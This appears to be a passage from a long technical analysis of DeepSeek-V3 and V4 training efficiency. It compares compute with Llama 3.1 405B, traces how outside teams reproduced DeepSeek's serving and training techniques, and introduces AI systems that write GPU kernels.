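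Most of the later improvement came from reducing communication overhead. Huang split every expert across all the GPUs to avoid sending tokens between them, an approach DeepSeek had avoided when it trained V3. The largest jump in his records, from about 26 to 60 tokens a second, came when he replaced AMD's standard code for adding up results across GPUs. The current version uses all eight GPUs and generates about 89 tokens a second for a single request. He cautions that these figures aren't one controlled series, because the software and tests changed along the way.

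The MI250 cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly, so the kernels unpack V4's 4-bit weights as they run. Expanding the weights to 8 bits in advance made one of the expert multiplications over 40% slower because the kernel had to load twice as much data. Huang lists this as one of ten ideas that were tried and rejected.

Like DeepSeek, Huang found it difficult to guarantee identical results. He made the port add the experts' results in a fixed order, but when he repeated a test with 16 long requests, two of the answers began with a different token. The port has run only on inputs much shorter than V4's million-token limit, and Huang tested its answers with simple checks, not a full quality benchmark.

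The port shows that one person can run a near-frontier model on an unsupported chip, given public weights and good libraries. Training would be much more work. It would need kernels for the backward pass, and errors like the misplaced blocks could damage the model's parameters before anyone noticed.

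## How much of the saving the engineering explains

Speedups for single kernels and schedules can't be added up to give the saving for a whole training run. Estimating that saving requires comparing V3 with a model of similar quality from another lab, usually Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on how far AI progress depends on compute, compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with Llama's 30.84 million. It names three advances behind V3's performance: the mixture-of-experts architecture, low-precision arithmetic, and a form of attention that compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens. The first is mainly a scientist's choice, the second depends on kernels, and the third mostly saves memory when the finished model is in use. The paper does not estimate how much each contributed.

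The GPU-hours a training run takes equal the number of operations it performs divided by the speed of each GPU. The architecture and the amount of text mostly determine the number of operations, while engineering affects the speed, so calculating both for each model shows where the gap in GPU-hours comes from. The estimates below are our own calculations from the companies' published figures, and neither company has reported them.

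### Two runs at the same speed

A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at

6 × active parameters × tokens

where the active parameters are those that each token uses. The 6 comes from the three matrix multiplications of a training step, each of which costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter and token.

For V3, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's model, for which the same rule gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations, matching the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta states. The GPU-hours for Meta's model come from its model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours cover only pre-training, to match the 14.8 trillion tokens used in that stage.

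| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters each token uses | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.6 |
| Operations per second per GPU | 343 trillion | 341 trillion | 1.0 |

Llama took 11.6 times as many GPU-hours as V3 because it needed 11.5 times as many operations, and the two runs were about equally fast per GPU. Nearly all of the difference in operations is due to V3's sparse architecture.

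Matching Meta's training speed per GPU was still an achievement for DeepSeek's engineers. Their model had to send tokens to experts, which Meta's dense model did not, and their chips had slower NVLink than Meta's H100s. Both clusters used links of 400 gigabits a second between servers, so the export rules slowed DeepSeek's communication only within each server. Most of its communication problem came from the architecture it had chosen.

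Assuming that the H800 has the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion BF16 operations a second, V3 averaged about 35% of that peak, and about 17% of the peak for FP8, the faster 8-bit format it used. Meta trained Llama in BF16 and measured 38% to 43% of the BF16 peak while the run was going. V3 therefore used a smaller share of its chips' capacity than Llama did, and needed FP8's extra speed to make up the difference.

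### How far to trust the comparison

The rule of thumb leaves out the part of attention in which tokens are compared with one another. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token for V3, where the rule gives 222 billion, and 2,448 billion for Llama, where it gives 2,430 billion. By their counts, V3 ran at 386 trillion operations a second per GPU and Llama at 344 trillion, so V3 was about 12% faster.

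The rule also leaves out V3's multi-token prediction module, which predicts one token further ahead. The module adds one layer to a model of 61, so it should raise the operations by only a few percent. It could have a larger effect on the number of tokens needed, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* suggests that the extra predictions may let a model learn more from the same text. Any such gain would have saved GPU-hours without changing the speed of the GPUs.

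The two companies may also have counted GPU-hours differently. Meta's card gives the total GPU time "required for training each model" without splitting it into stages. At the 400 trillion operations a second that Meta measured for its main configuration, pre-training would have taken about 26 million GPU-hours. The other 4.5 million in Meta's total presumably cover interruptions and other work, possibly including later training on long texts, which used about 800 billion tokens.

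DeepSeek's total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours may leave out time lost to failures. It is exactly the reported rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. A measured total would rarely be such a round multiple, so DeepSeek probably multiplied a steady speed by the number of tokens. If so, it would be fairer to compare V3 with Meta's speed while running, 380 to 430 trillion operations a second per GPU, and V3 would be 10% to 20% slower.

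Depending on these choices, V3's GPUs were somewhere between 20% slower and 12% faster than Meta's. Differences this small don't come close to explaining a gap of more than eleven times. But Meta had the harder job of coordinating up to 16,384 GPUs, eight times as many as DeepSeek. When Meta went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, the speed of each GPU fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations a second, because each copy of the model received a smaller share of the batch.

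The comparison is also fair only if the models are equally good. In their developers' own tests, V3 scored 88.5 and Llama 88.6 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The scores were 75.9 and 73.3 on the harder MMLU-Pro, and 59.1 and 51.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These results support DeepSeek's claim, but they also reflect differences in training text and post-training, so architecture may not account for all of the saved operations.

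The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B also favours V3. Meta chose Llama's size to suit a very large budget, and found in its own experiments that results change little near the best size. Zhao and colleagues put a dense 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series at 394 billion operations per token, only 1.6 times V3's figure. By this measure the saving is far smaller than eleven times, although DeepSeek reports that V3 outperforms the other open models of its time, which would include the Qwen model.

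### V3 without its engineering

V3 would have been much slower without the engineering, so equal speed per GPU doesn't mean that the engineering contributed nothing. DeepSeek says that computation and communication took about equal time and that FP8 in theory doubles the speed of arithmetic, which together give a rough upper limit on the speedup from the engineering.

Suppose the computation for a piece of work takes one unit of time in FP8. If exchanging tokens also takes one unit, running the exchange at the same time as the computation saves up to half the time. Returning to BF16 would double the computation to two units. It would also lengthen the exchange to about 1.3 units, because tokens would go out at two bytes per number instead of one, raising the round-trip total from three bytes per number to four.

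| Version of V3 | Computation | Communication | Total time | Pre-training GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As DeepSeek trained it | 1 | 1, hidden | 1 | 2.7 million |
| Communication not hidden | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 million |
| BF16, communication hidden | 2 | 1.3, hidden | 2 | 5.3 million |
| BF16, communication not hidden | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 8.9 million |

Each technique therefore cuts GPU-hours by at most a factor of about two. Together they cut them by a factor of about 3.3 rather than four, because BF16 doubles computation time but lengthens communication by only a third. Training with neither technique would have taken 8.9 million GPU-hours, still less than a third of Llama's total.

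The true gains were probably smaller. Twenty of the 132 SMs handled communication instead of arithmetic, attention stayed in higher precision, and moving partial sums between the two kinds of core added overhead. Accounting for only the first of these reduces the gain from hiding communication from a factor of two to about 1.7.

On the other hand, the table assumes kernels that move tokens as efficiently as V3's. Without forwarding inside servers, traffic between servers would roughly double. Training without any of these techniques would then take about 12 million GPU-hours, 4.7 times what V3 took. The table also omits the saving from shorter idle time at the start and end of each pipeline step, which is small when a step contains many micro-batches.

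Some outside evidence supports a factor of this size. The Shenzhen team that trained DeepSeek-V4 further on Huawei chips put nearly three times as much of the chips' peak speed into useful computation as the public recipe did. That project started from poorly adapted software on an unfamiliar chip, so its gain reflects how much a run can lose when nobody has done the engineering. A competent team using the public tools of 2024 would have started from a better position. Nobody has trained V3 with those tools to measure the difference, and the gains from overlap in the University of Washington's much smaller tests were only 6% to 13%.

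### Can the credit be divided?

One could reply that the comparison credits the architecture with savings it could not have produced without the engineering. If the GPUs had spent half their time waiting for tokens, DeepSeek might have chosen a less sparse model, or one with fewer and wider experts. The kernels are part of the reason it could use the design it did.

We can use the upper limits to quantify this reply by supposing that Meta had also used FP8 and gained the full factor of two. Hiding the exchange of tokens would not have helped Meta, because a dense model has no such exchange. The table shows pre-training GPU-hours for the four combinations, of which only the top left and bottom right are real training runs.

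| | Without V3's techniques | With V3's techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 30.8 million | 15.4 million |
| Sparse model (DeepSeek-V3) | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |

The table's columns show that the sparse architecture saves a factor of 3.5 without the engineering and 5.8 with it. Its rows show that the engineering saves a factor of 2 on the dense model and 3.3 on the sparse one. The two savings taken alone multiply to 7, but the combined saving is 11.6. The difference comes from hiding the communication, which helps only if a lab has chosen an architecture that needs a lot of communication.

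There is no neutral way to divide that last part between architecture and engineering. If the lab chooses the architecture first and the engineers then make it fast, the engineers get credit for a factor of 3.3, or 4.7 if forwarding within servers counts too. If their techniques come first, they get credit for a factor of 2. All three figures are upper limits, since they assume the full theoretical doubling from FP8. Measured as the difference in speed between the two actual runs, the engineers' share is close to nothing, because Meta's engineers were also very good.

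Meta's run also involved unusual low-level engineering. Its team wrote its own version of Nvidia's NCCL and sent small control messages ahead of other traffic so that they would not get stuck in the network's switches. It changed the pipeline schedule to allow any number of micro-batches per step, and built tools to predict the speed and memory use of different ways of splitting the model. It also ran a cluster of 24,000 GPUs without the usual method of controlling network congestion. Because both engineering teams were strong, their equal speed per GPU is little evidence of what a weak team would have achieved.

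Meta considered a mixture of experts but decided against it "to maximize training stability". It described this as one of its ways of managing complexity. The choice partly supports the engineers' case, because a lab will give up a large saving in arithmetic if it doubts it can train the sparse model reliably. But Meta's doubt was about stability, which depends at least as much on how the model learns as on its kernels.

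### Time lost to failures

DeepSeek says it never had to roll back V3's training because of a loss spike. Meta says its largest model had few loss spikes and that it never had to intervene to correct a diverging run. The two runs look about equally stable numerically, although DeepSeek achieved this with a sparse model and 8-bit arithmetic.

Meta published much more about broken hardware, which is a separate issue. Its run stopped 466 times during 54 days of pre-training. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for example for firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware fault in about 78% of the unexpected stops. Faulty GPUs were the largest single cause, and others included software bugs, network switches, cables and power supplies.

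Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If that figure holds for the 54 days, the 466 stops took up at most about 130 hours, an average of 17 minutes each. If each stop had lasted an hour, the run would have lost more than a third of its time. Engineers reduced the lost time by making start-up and the saving of model copies faster, and by recording every communication event so they could quickly find out why a run had stalled. Automatic systems handled almost all of the stops, and only three needed significant manual work.

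Some faults slow a run without stopping it. One slow GPU can hold back thousands of others, and this looks like slow communication. Meta wrote tools that pick out the few groups of GPUs most likely to be at fault, so that engineers can investigate them. It also found that training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day, because the chips ran more slowly in the midday heat.

DeepSeek has not published comparable counts of unexpected stops for V3. At Meta's rate of roughly one per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 2,048 GPUs would stop about once a day, or some 55 times during V3's official training. Small clusters have the advantage of stopping less often, but this can explain little of V3's saving, because even a run with no failures would have gained only about a tenth over Meta's. Recovery matters far more to the largest developers, whose clusters fail more often because they contain more parts.

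### The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4

Only the first half of the calculation is possible for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4*. V3's abstract gave the GPU-hours for the whole run, but V4's abstract and introduction give only parameter and token counts.

| | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | GPU-hours at V3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million |
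| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million |

The last column is a projection, and the real totals could differ considerably. V4 changed the attention method, added vectors passed between layers and used newer kernels, all of which affect speed. A later generation of chips would change the figures again.

The larger model used about three times as many training operations as V3 but only about a quarter as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which was by then an old model. V4-Flash used about a quarter fewer than V3, though it was trained on more than twice as much text, with about a third as many active parameters. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the V4-Flash base model still beat that of V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, on most benchmarks. A saving in operations comes from the model's design, data and optimizer, since faster kernels would not reduce the number of operations.

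### What it took to find the techniques

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations that DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3 used and assigned each to one of six categories. Barnett, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went back to the paper that introduced each innovation and estimated how many operations that paper's experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

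| Category | Innovations | Needed negligible operations | Used in DeepSeek-V3 | Used in Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Efficiencies (cheaper steps) | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Scaling training (many GPUs) | 9 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Training (optimizers, losses) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 9 | 17 | 24 |

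Low-level systems engineering corresponds roughly to two categories, efficiencies and scaling training, which together hold 16 of the 36. Llama 3 used 11 of those 16 and V3 used 6, so the lean lab behind V3 did not use more published engineering than the large lab behind Llama 3.

DeepSeek developed five of the catalogue's 17 entries for V3: its version of the mixture of experts, its compressed attention, a check on a training method for code, its way of balancing experts, and its form of multi-token prediction. All five are in the architecture and training categories. But the catalogue understates DeepSeek's engineering because it mostly lists earlier work that V3's developers cited. It includes the idea of giving warps different jobs and an earlier FP8 method, and leaves out DualPipe and DeepSeek's own kernels.

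Eight of the 16 engineering techniques needed negligible operations to test, and only one other innovation did. Many of the 16 rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so a developer can check them with a few forward and backward passes instead of training a model. The three low-precision methods are exceptions, because rounding changes the result. The FP8 method that DeepSeek built on took about 10²³ operations, or a thirtieth of V3's pre-training.

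Developing the engineering techniques also took many GPUs at once. Barnett gives hardware speeds for 23 innovations. Nine used hardware running at more than 10,000 trillion operations a second, roughly ten H100s, and all nine are engineering techniques. The largest setup was equivalent to nearly 500 H100s. DeepSeek had 2,048 H800s, about four times as many, so its engineers had more than enough hardware to develop such techniques.

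Barnett's estimates of the computation needed to develop DeepSeek's five innovations add up to about 5 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of V3's pre-training. At V3's training speed, that is about 436,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek's published cost does not include. Barnett regards such figures as lower limits on the computation developers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments.

Barnett's main conclusion is that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. Scher accepts the count but adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a lab needs much more compute to find out which ones to trust. Barnett acknowledges this too, since most of his figures cover only the first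 paper on each idea. The compute behind new innovations is also growing, with operations rising about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold.

The catalogue counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 1% of a run or half of it. Barnett suggests that future work measure how much compute each one saves. Until someone does, the count of 16 engineering techniques cannot show what share of the saving came from engineering, and the comparison of operations and speed remains the more direct evidence.

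## How quickly others copied the techniques

The engineers who made DeepSeek-V3's training fast would matter less to an inspector if any competent team could soon copy their techniques. DeepSeek made that easier by publishing much of its code two months after the V3 report.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* (2025) lists the releases day by day, starting on 24 February 2025.

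| Day | Release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FlashMLA | Computes V3's attention when a finished model answers requests |
| 2 | DeepEP | Moves tokens between GPUs and their experts |
| 3 | DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices in 8 bits |
| 4 | DualPipe, EPLB and profiling data | A pipeline schedule, a tool that evens out the load by duplicating busy experts, and recordings of how computation and communication overlap |
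| 5 | 3FS | A file system that feeds training data to the GPUs and saves copies of the model |
| 6 | Overview of the serving system | Explains how the pieces work together, with production figures |

DeepSeek wrote that it used this code in its own online service, but it did not release HAI-LLM, the framework that joins the pieces into a training run. Its list of public releases includes model weights, inference code and technical reports but no training code. Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech* also describes the training data and the full framework as restricted.

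HAI-LLM began as a fairly ordinary program. An early DeepSeek paper, quoted in sichengblog's *DeepSeek Model Training Techniques*, describes it as combining the standard ways of splitting a model across GPUs, "as done in Megatron", Nvidia's public training library. The valuable part is probably what DeepSeek added for V3, especially the overlapped forward and backward step, which users of DualPipe's public code must write themselves. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a framework built on V3's, so DeepSeek has used the unpublished code for two generations of models.

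DeepSeek also did not release the full program that serves its models. In April 2025 it explained that the program was based on a version of vLLM, a public serving program, that was more than a year old. DeepSeek had heavily adapted the code to its own models and tied it to its internal cluster tools, and the company had too few people to maintain a large public project. These reasons suggest that the full code would have been of limited use to another lab. DeepSeek promised instead to contribute separate components, and to work with outside developers before each new release so that its models would run well from the first day.

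### A close copy of the serving system in ten weeks

On 5 May 2025, ten weeks after DeepEP came out, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* described how the developers of SGLang, another public serving program, had reproduced DeepSeek's system on 96 H100s. They measured separately how fast each eight-GPU server read input and wrote answers, and compared the results with DeepSeek's published profile.

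| Tokens per second per server | DeepSeek's profile | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Reading input, real load on the experts | 62,713 | 50,302 |
| Reading input, load artificially balanced | 62,713 | 59,337 |
| Writing answers, multi-token prediction simulated | 18,598 | 17,373 |

SGLang came close to DeepSeek's speed. It processed input 20% more slowly with a realistic load and about 6% more slowly with a simulated balanced load. It generated answers 6.6% more slowly, but the developers only simulated DeepSeek's method of predicting several tokens at a time and assumed that 70% of the predictions would be right. SGLang also ran on H100s, which have faster NVLink than DeepSeek's H800s.

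Besides installing the libraries, SGLang's developers had to write their own version of a technique DeepSeek had described, which splits a batch in two so that one half computes while the other communicates. They found that one of DeepEP's functions makes the CPU wait until the GPU has received data from other GPUs. Calling that function before queuing any computation left the GPU idle, so they queued the computation first. The overlap then raised reading speed by 27% to 35%. When each GPU was writing only 32 tokens at a time, however, it lowered writing speed by 27%, because small batches make the kernels inefficient.

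DeepSeek's profiling data helped SGLang's developers find performance problems. SGLang's combine step, which returns the experts' results, took twice as long as DeepSeek's. The developers suspected that their attention kernels were finishing early and leaving the communication kernel waiting. When they slowed attention to match DeepSeek's profile, the difference disappeared. Without the profile, they might have spent weeks improving a communication kernel that was already fast enough.

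The post thanks 45 people by name, from the SGLang project, Nvidia, LinkedIn, a cloud company and several other software projects. That number is only a rough measure of the effort, because the list is incomplete and some of those people may have contributed little time. It is still a large group for copying a system whose main kernels were already public, though groups of that size are far from rare in an industry this large.

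The copy continued to improve. In June 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reported 7,583 output tokens a second per GPU, 2.7 times the H100 figure, on the GB200, a Blackwell system that connects 72 GPUs by NVLink. By September LMSYS had reached 13,386 on the same system, partly by using 4-bit experts. vLLM also added a way to spread experts over many GPUs and reports 2,200 tokens a second per H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

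Uneven load took longer to fix. Sixteen months after DeepSeek released its balancing tool, LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (June 2026) introduced two more balancing methods because some GPUs were still receiving more work than others.

### Copying the training methods

DeepSeek's training is harder to copy than its serving because training needs a backward pass, has to stay numerically stable for weeks, and depends on a framework the company never released.

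Nvidia's public library, Megatron Core, provides the best comparison. In March 2026 *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reported that the library processed 1,412 tokens a second per GPU in a V3 benchmark on 1,024 H100s, using DeepSeek's DeepEP, 8-bit arithmetic and overlapped communication. DeepSeek's reported rate for V3, 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, is equivalent to about 1,540 tokens a second per GPU. The public library was about 8% slower, fifteen months after the V3 report.

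Nvidia had several advantages in this comparison. Its H100s had faster NVLink than DeepSeek's H800s, its cluster was half the size, and the benchmark forced tokens to spread evenly over the experts. DeepSeek's figure may leave out time lost to failures, but a benchmark would too. Nvidia was still slightly slower, which reflects very well on DeepSeek's engineers. But by March 2026, a lab that could match Nvidia's settings could get more than 90% of DeepSeek's speed without hiring those engineers. Some of these features may have reached the library earlier, so fifteen months is an upper limit on the delay.

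Newer chips made more difference than the remaining gap. On the GB200, the same library processed 4,020 tokens a second per GPU. At that rate, processing V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 1 million GPU-hours instead of 2.7 million.

Nvidia also measured the gain from 8-bit training. On the GB200, V3 ran 22% faster in FP8 than in BF16, where it reached 3,298 tokens a second. That is far below the doubling that FP8 could give in theory. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication takes less than half of V3's execution time, so doubling its speed could make the whole run at most about a third faster. The GB200 is newer than the chips DeepSeek used and has different bottlenecks, but the result suggests that FP8 may have saved DeepSeek much less than a factor of two.

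Nvidia copied DualPipe's main benefit without its two-way feed. Its library keeps the older 1F1B schedule and overlaps the exchange of tokens with the experts' computation. *MoE All-to-All Overlap*, from the documentation of LoongForge, another public training framework, describes a similar feature and credits DualPipe as its inspiration. Labs using LoongForge can turn the feature on with settings in the launch command instead of writing the overlapped step themselves.

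Not every framework reached this point. In the University of Washington tests, TorchTitan gained much less from overlap than the researchers' own system did.

### The first 43 days of DeepSeek-V4

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, public software could run it immediately. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* announced support for serving the model and training it further with reinforcement learning. The developers used DeepSeek's own DeepEP, DeepGEMM and FlashMLA, and adapted other kernels written for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, in the open project Slime.

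V4's new form of attention still needed new kernels. One picks the 512 most relevant pieces of compressed text from up to 256,000 candidates. A simple version took more than 100 microseconds, longer than the attention calculation that followed. The developers cut this to about 15 microseconds by narrowing down the candidates without sorting them all.

The post names 25 authors and contributors, at least three of whom are also in the 2025 list. They thank DeepSeek for collaborating on the launch, so they had more than the published report to work from. First-day support therefore shows how fast a team could work with a year's practice on DeepSeek's models and the company's help, and a newcomer with only the report would have taken longer.

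The training support was less mature than the serving support. The developers rebuilt most of V4's operations inside Megatron and tested them by training the smaller V4 model on 32 GPUs. The model's scores rose steadily, which shows that the code worked, but the post gives no training speed to compare with DeepSeek's. To avoid random numerical spikes, they restricted several standard libraries to modes that always give the same result, which reduced throughput by 10% to 15%. DeepSeek had written its own kernels to avoid most of this slowdown.

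Shan, Quilici and Chen work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark of AI chips. Their *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang ran V4 on Nvidia's GPUs from the first day without major problems, but Nvidia's own serving library, TensorRT-LLM, did not.

The fault was in a fused kernel that handles the four vectors each token carries between layers. Its programmers wrote it for vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size in the smaller V4 model, but the larger model uses 7,168. At first the library stopped with an error when given the larger model. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers then removed the check without adding support for the larger size. For more than a week the library ran the model without crashing but produced invalid text. SemiAnalysis staff had traced the problem by day nine and wrote the fix,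 which Nvidia accepted a few days later.

This account comes from the people who supplied the fix, and they call the problem simple. Someone had to notice that a kernel was silently giving wrong results and work out why, which did not take a rare kernel writer. Outsiders did this sooner than the company that designed the chip.

AMD's chips took longer to run the model at a useful speed. On the first day, V4 ran on AMD's MI355X at one or two tokens a second per user, too slow to use. From that very low baseline, a team of AMD engineers made it more than 100 times faster by day 26. Nearly all of the gain came from replacing slow PyTorch code with optimized kernels, some of them written in the tile languages Triton and TileLang. Serving the model across several AMD servers still did not work.

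Performance also improved on chips that had worked from the start:

- On Nvidia's B300, SGLang became three times as fast in less than a week, after its developers adopted DeepSeek's fused expert kernel and changed how many GPUs shared the experts.
- On the B200, vLLM went from about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt of power to nearly 500,000 by 5 June. The hardware and its power use stayed the same, so this gain came from software.

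Shan and colleagues say that tuning V4's inference took "thousands of engineering hours". At 40 hours a week, 2,000 hours over the six weeks would be full-time work for about eight people, and the real number could be several times that. The work is concentrated in a few teams. The developers of vLLM and SGLang have founded companies that each raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the improvements went into these two public programs, where any lab can use them.

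Huawei's engineers also had V4 running on the first day. Shan and colleagues note that only Nvidia's software ran V3 on its first day, and that Huawei's chips have served part of DeepSeek's official traffic since V4's launch. DeepSeek had partly adapted V4 to those chips, so again the engineers had its help.

### Other models, labs and chips

LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (July 2025) applied the serving methods to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on 128 H200s. This let users run Kimi K2 efficiently without Moonshot's own software. Slime's kernels for GLM-5 were also reused for DeepSeek's model.

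A different chip required more new work. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes how Ant Group, a large Chinese financial technology company, tuned DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 for the H20, another Nvidia GPU for the Chinese market. Its engineers wrote an overlap method for small batches, a load balancer that reduces traffic between servers, and their own diagnostic tools. Each server reached 5,700 output tokens a second. The engineers used SGLang, as the H100 team had, but their best settings were different.

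Pangu Ultra MoE and TeleChat3-MoE each use their own methods to overlap communication with computation, but their reported efficiency figures measure different things and can't be ranked against each other.

The Shenzhen team's work on V4 is more useful here because it shows how much a team improved on public code, by a factor of nearly three on a Huawei chip with weaker software. Much less remained to be gained on Nvidia's H100 because DeepSeek, Nvidia and many outsiders had already tuned code for it.

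### Writing the knowledge down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. Several organisations have tried to write this kind of knowledge down. The textbook from Google DeepMind teaches readers to calculate how fast a model should run on a given cluster. Nvidia's engineers went further in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, which includes the procedure they use to tune a run:

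1. Find a way of splitting the model that fits into memory. One tool imitates a whole cluster on a single GPU, so engineers can test a layout without reserving the machines.
2. Choose the layout with the least communication, and keep the exchange of tokens inside a group of GPUs connected by NVLink if possible.
3. Record a training step, find what the GPUs are waiting for, fix it, and start again, because each repair usually exposes another bottleneck.

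For the third step, the guide lists symptoms and remedies. If the recording shows gaps between kernels, for example, the CPU is launching them too slowly, and the remedy is to reduce the number of launches. A beginner can now look up the kind of diagnosis that an experienced engineer makes from memory.

Looking up a technique is often not enough. In the guide, Nvidia's engineers warn that having many techniques "does not automatically translate into high performance", because the techniques interfere with one another. The settings also depend heavily on the hardware, as the engineers' settings for V3 on two systems show.

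| | 1,024 H100s | 256 GB200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Pipeline stages | 8 | 4 |
| GPUs sharing each attention layer | 2 | 1 |
| Overlap of token exchange and computation | Essential | Not used |
| Main bottleneck | Traffic between servers | CPU launching kernels |

On the H100s, a standard exchange of tokens would take nearly half of each training step, which agrees with DeepSeek's ratio of roughly 1:1 between computation and communication. Hiding this delay requires extra memory, which the engineers could spare only because 8-bit training had halved activation memory. On the GB200, the 64 GPUs that share a layer's experts fit inside one NVLink group, so there was little delay to hide. But the faster arithmetic left the GPUs waiting for the CPU, which the engineers dealt with mainly by recording sequences of kernel launches and replaying each sequence as a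 single launch.

A lab that copied the H100 settings onto a GB200 would therefore use memory to hide a delay that hardly exists there, and would leave the GB200's actual delay in place. Nvidia's engineers found both sets of settings by trial and say that better ones may exist, because nobody can test every combination for a model of this size. A lab with the same model and chips can copy their settings, but if it changes either, it has to repeat at least part of the search.

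Commercial services show a similar spread in performance. vLLM's developers report that in one deployment the program ran DeepSeek-V3.2 at 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times the speed most providers reported for the same model. Tuning explains only part of the gap, because providers use different chips and some deliberately serve more users at lower speed. But vLLM is free, and its developers say the improvements behind this result are already in the public version or on their way there, so secret code can't be the reason the others were slower.

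## AI systems that write kernels

Nvidia's engineers found their settings for DeepSeek-V3 by trial and error, and a lab that changes its model or its chips has to repeat part of that search. AI systems can now do some of this work for individual kernels. If they eventually do most of it, the ability to write a fast kernel will no longer be scarce, because any lab can buy access to the same systems.

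### How the loop works

The usual design is a language model that can run code. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, a benchmark from Alibaba and two Chinese universities, set theirs up as follows:

1. The model reads a description of an operation, the sizes of its inputs, and a slow but correct version in PyTorch.
2. It writes a kernel in Triton.
3. It compiles and runs the kernel, and uses Nvidia's profiler to find out what the kernel is waiting for.
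4. It submits the kernel to a separate program, which compares the results with PyTorch's and measures the time.
5. It revises the kernel and tries again, for up to 350 turns. The system keeps the fastest version that passed every check.

Kernel work suits this loop because the feedback is quick and cheap. A timing measurement takes a few seconds. Li and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 cost $632 at list prices for 26 kernels, or about $24 each, not counting the GPUs. An AI system that proposed 4-bit training recipes would wait much longer for each score, because only long training runs show which recipe is best.

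### From KernelBench to expert kernels

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that most later work builds on. It has 250 pieces of PyTorch code: single operations, sequences of operations, and complete networks. A kernel succeeds if it is correct and faster than PyTorch. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), a paper on automating research, the best models succeeded at the first attempt on 12% of the single operations, 36% of the sequences and 12% of the networks. Ten rounds of feedback raised the success rate of DeepSeek's R1 model on the sequences from 36% to 72%.

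Models have improved a lot since then. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 56 of the single operations. The model wrote correct kernels for 91% of them, and 22 of the kernels beat the fastest of three PyTorch baselines, typically by about a quarter.

PyTorch is a weak baseline, however. Li and colleagues compared their models' kernels with kernels that specialists wrote for software such as vLLM and SGLang. They chose operations for which the specialists had found a better algorithm or a better way to move the data, including sending tokens to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and back.

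One of these comes from Muon, an optimizer that turns each gradient matrix into a nearly orthogonal one before the update. It starts from a wide matrix X, for example 4,096 × 11,008 numbers, and improves it in five steps. Each step computes the square matrix R = XXᵀ and replaces X with PX, where

P = aI + bR + cR²

Here I is the identity matrix, and a, b and c are fixed numbers that differ from step to step. The plain version uses the wide matrix in two multiplications per step, or ten in all. But every step multiplies X from the left, so a kernel can first combine the steps:

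X₅ = (P₄P₃P₂P₁P₀) X₀

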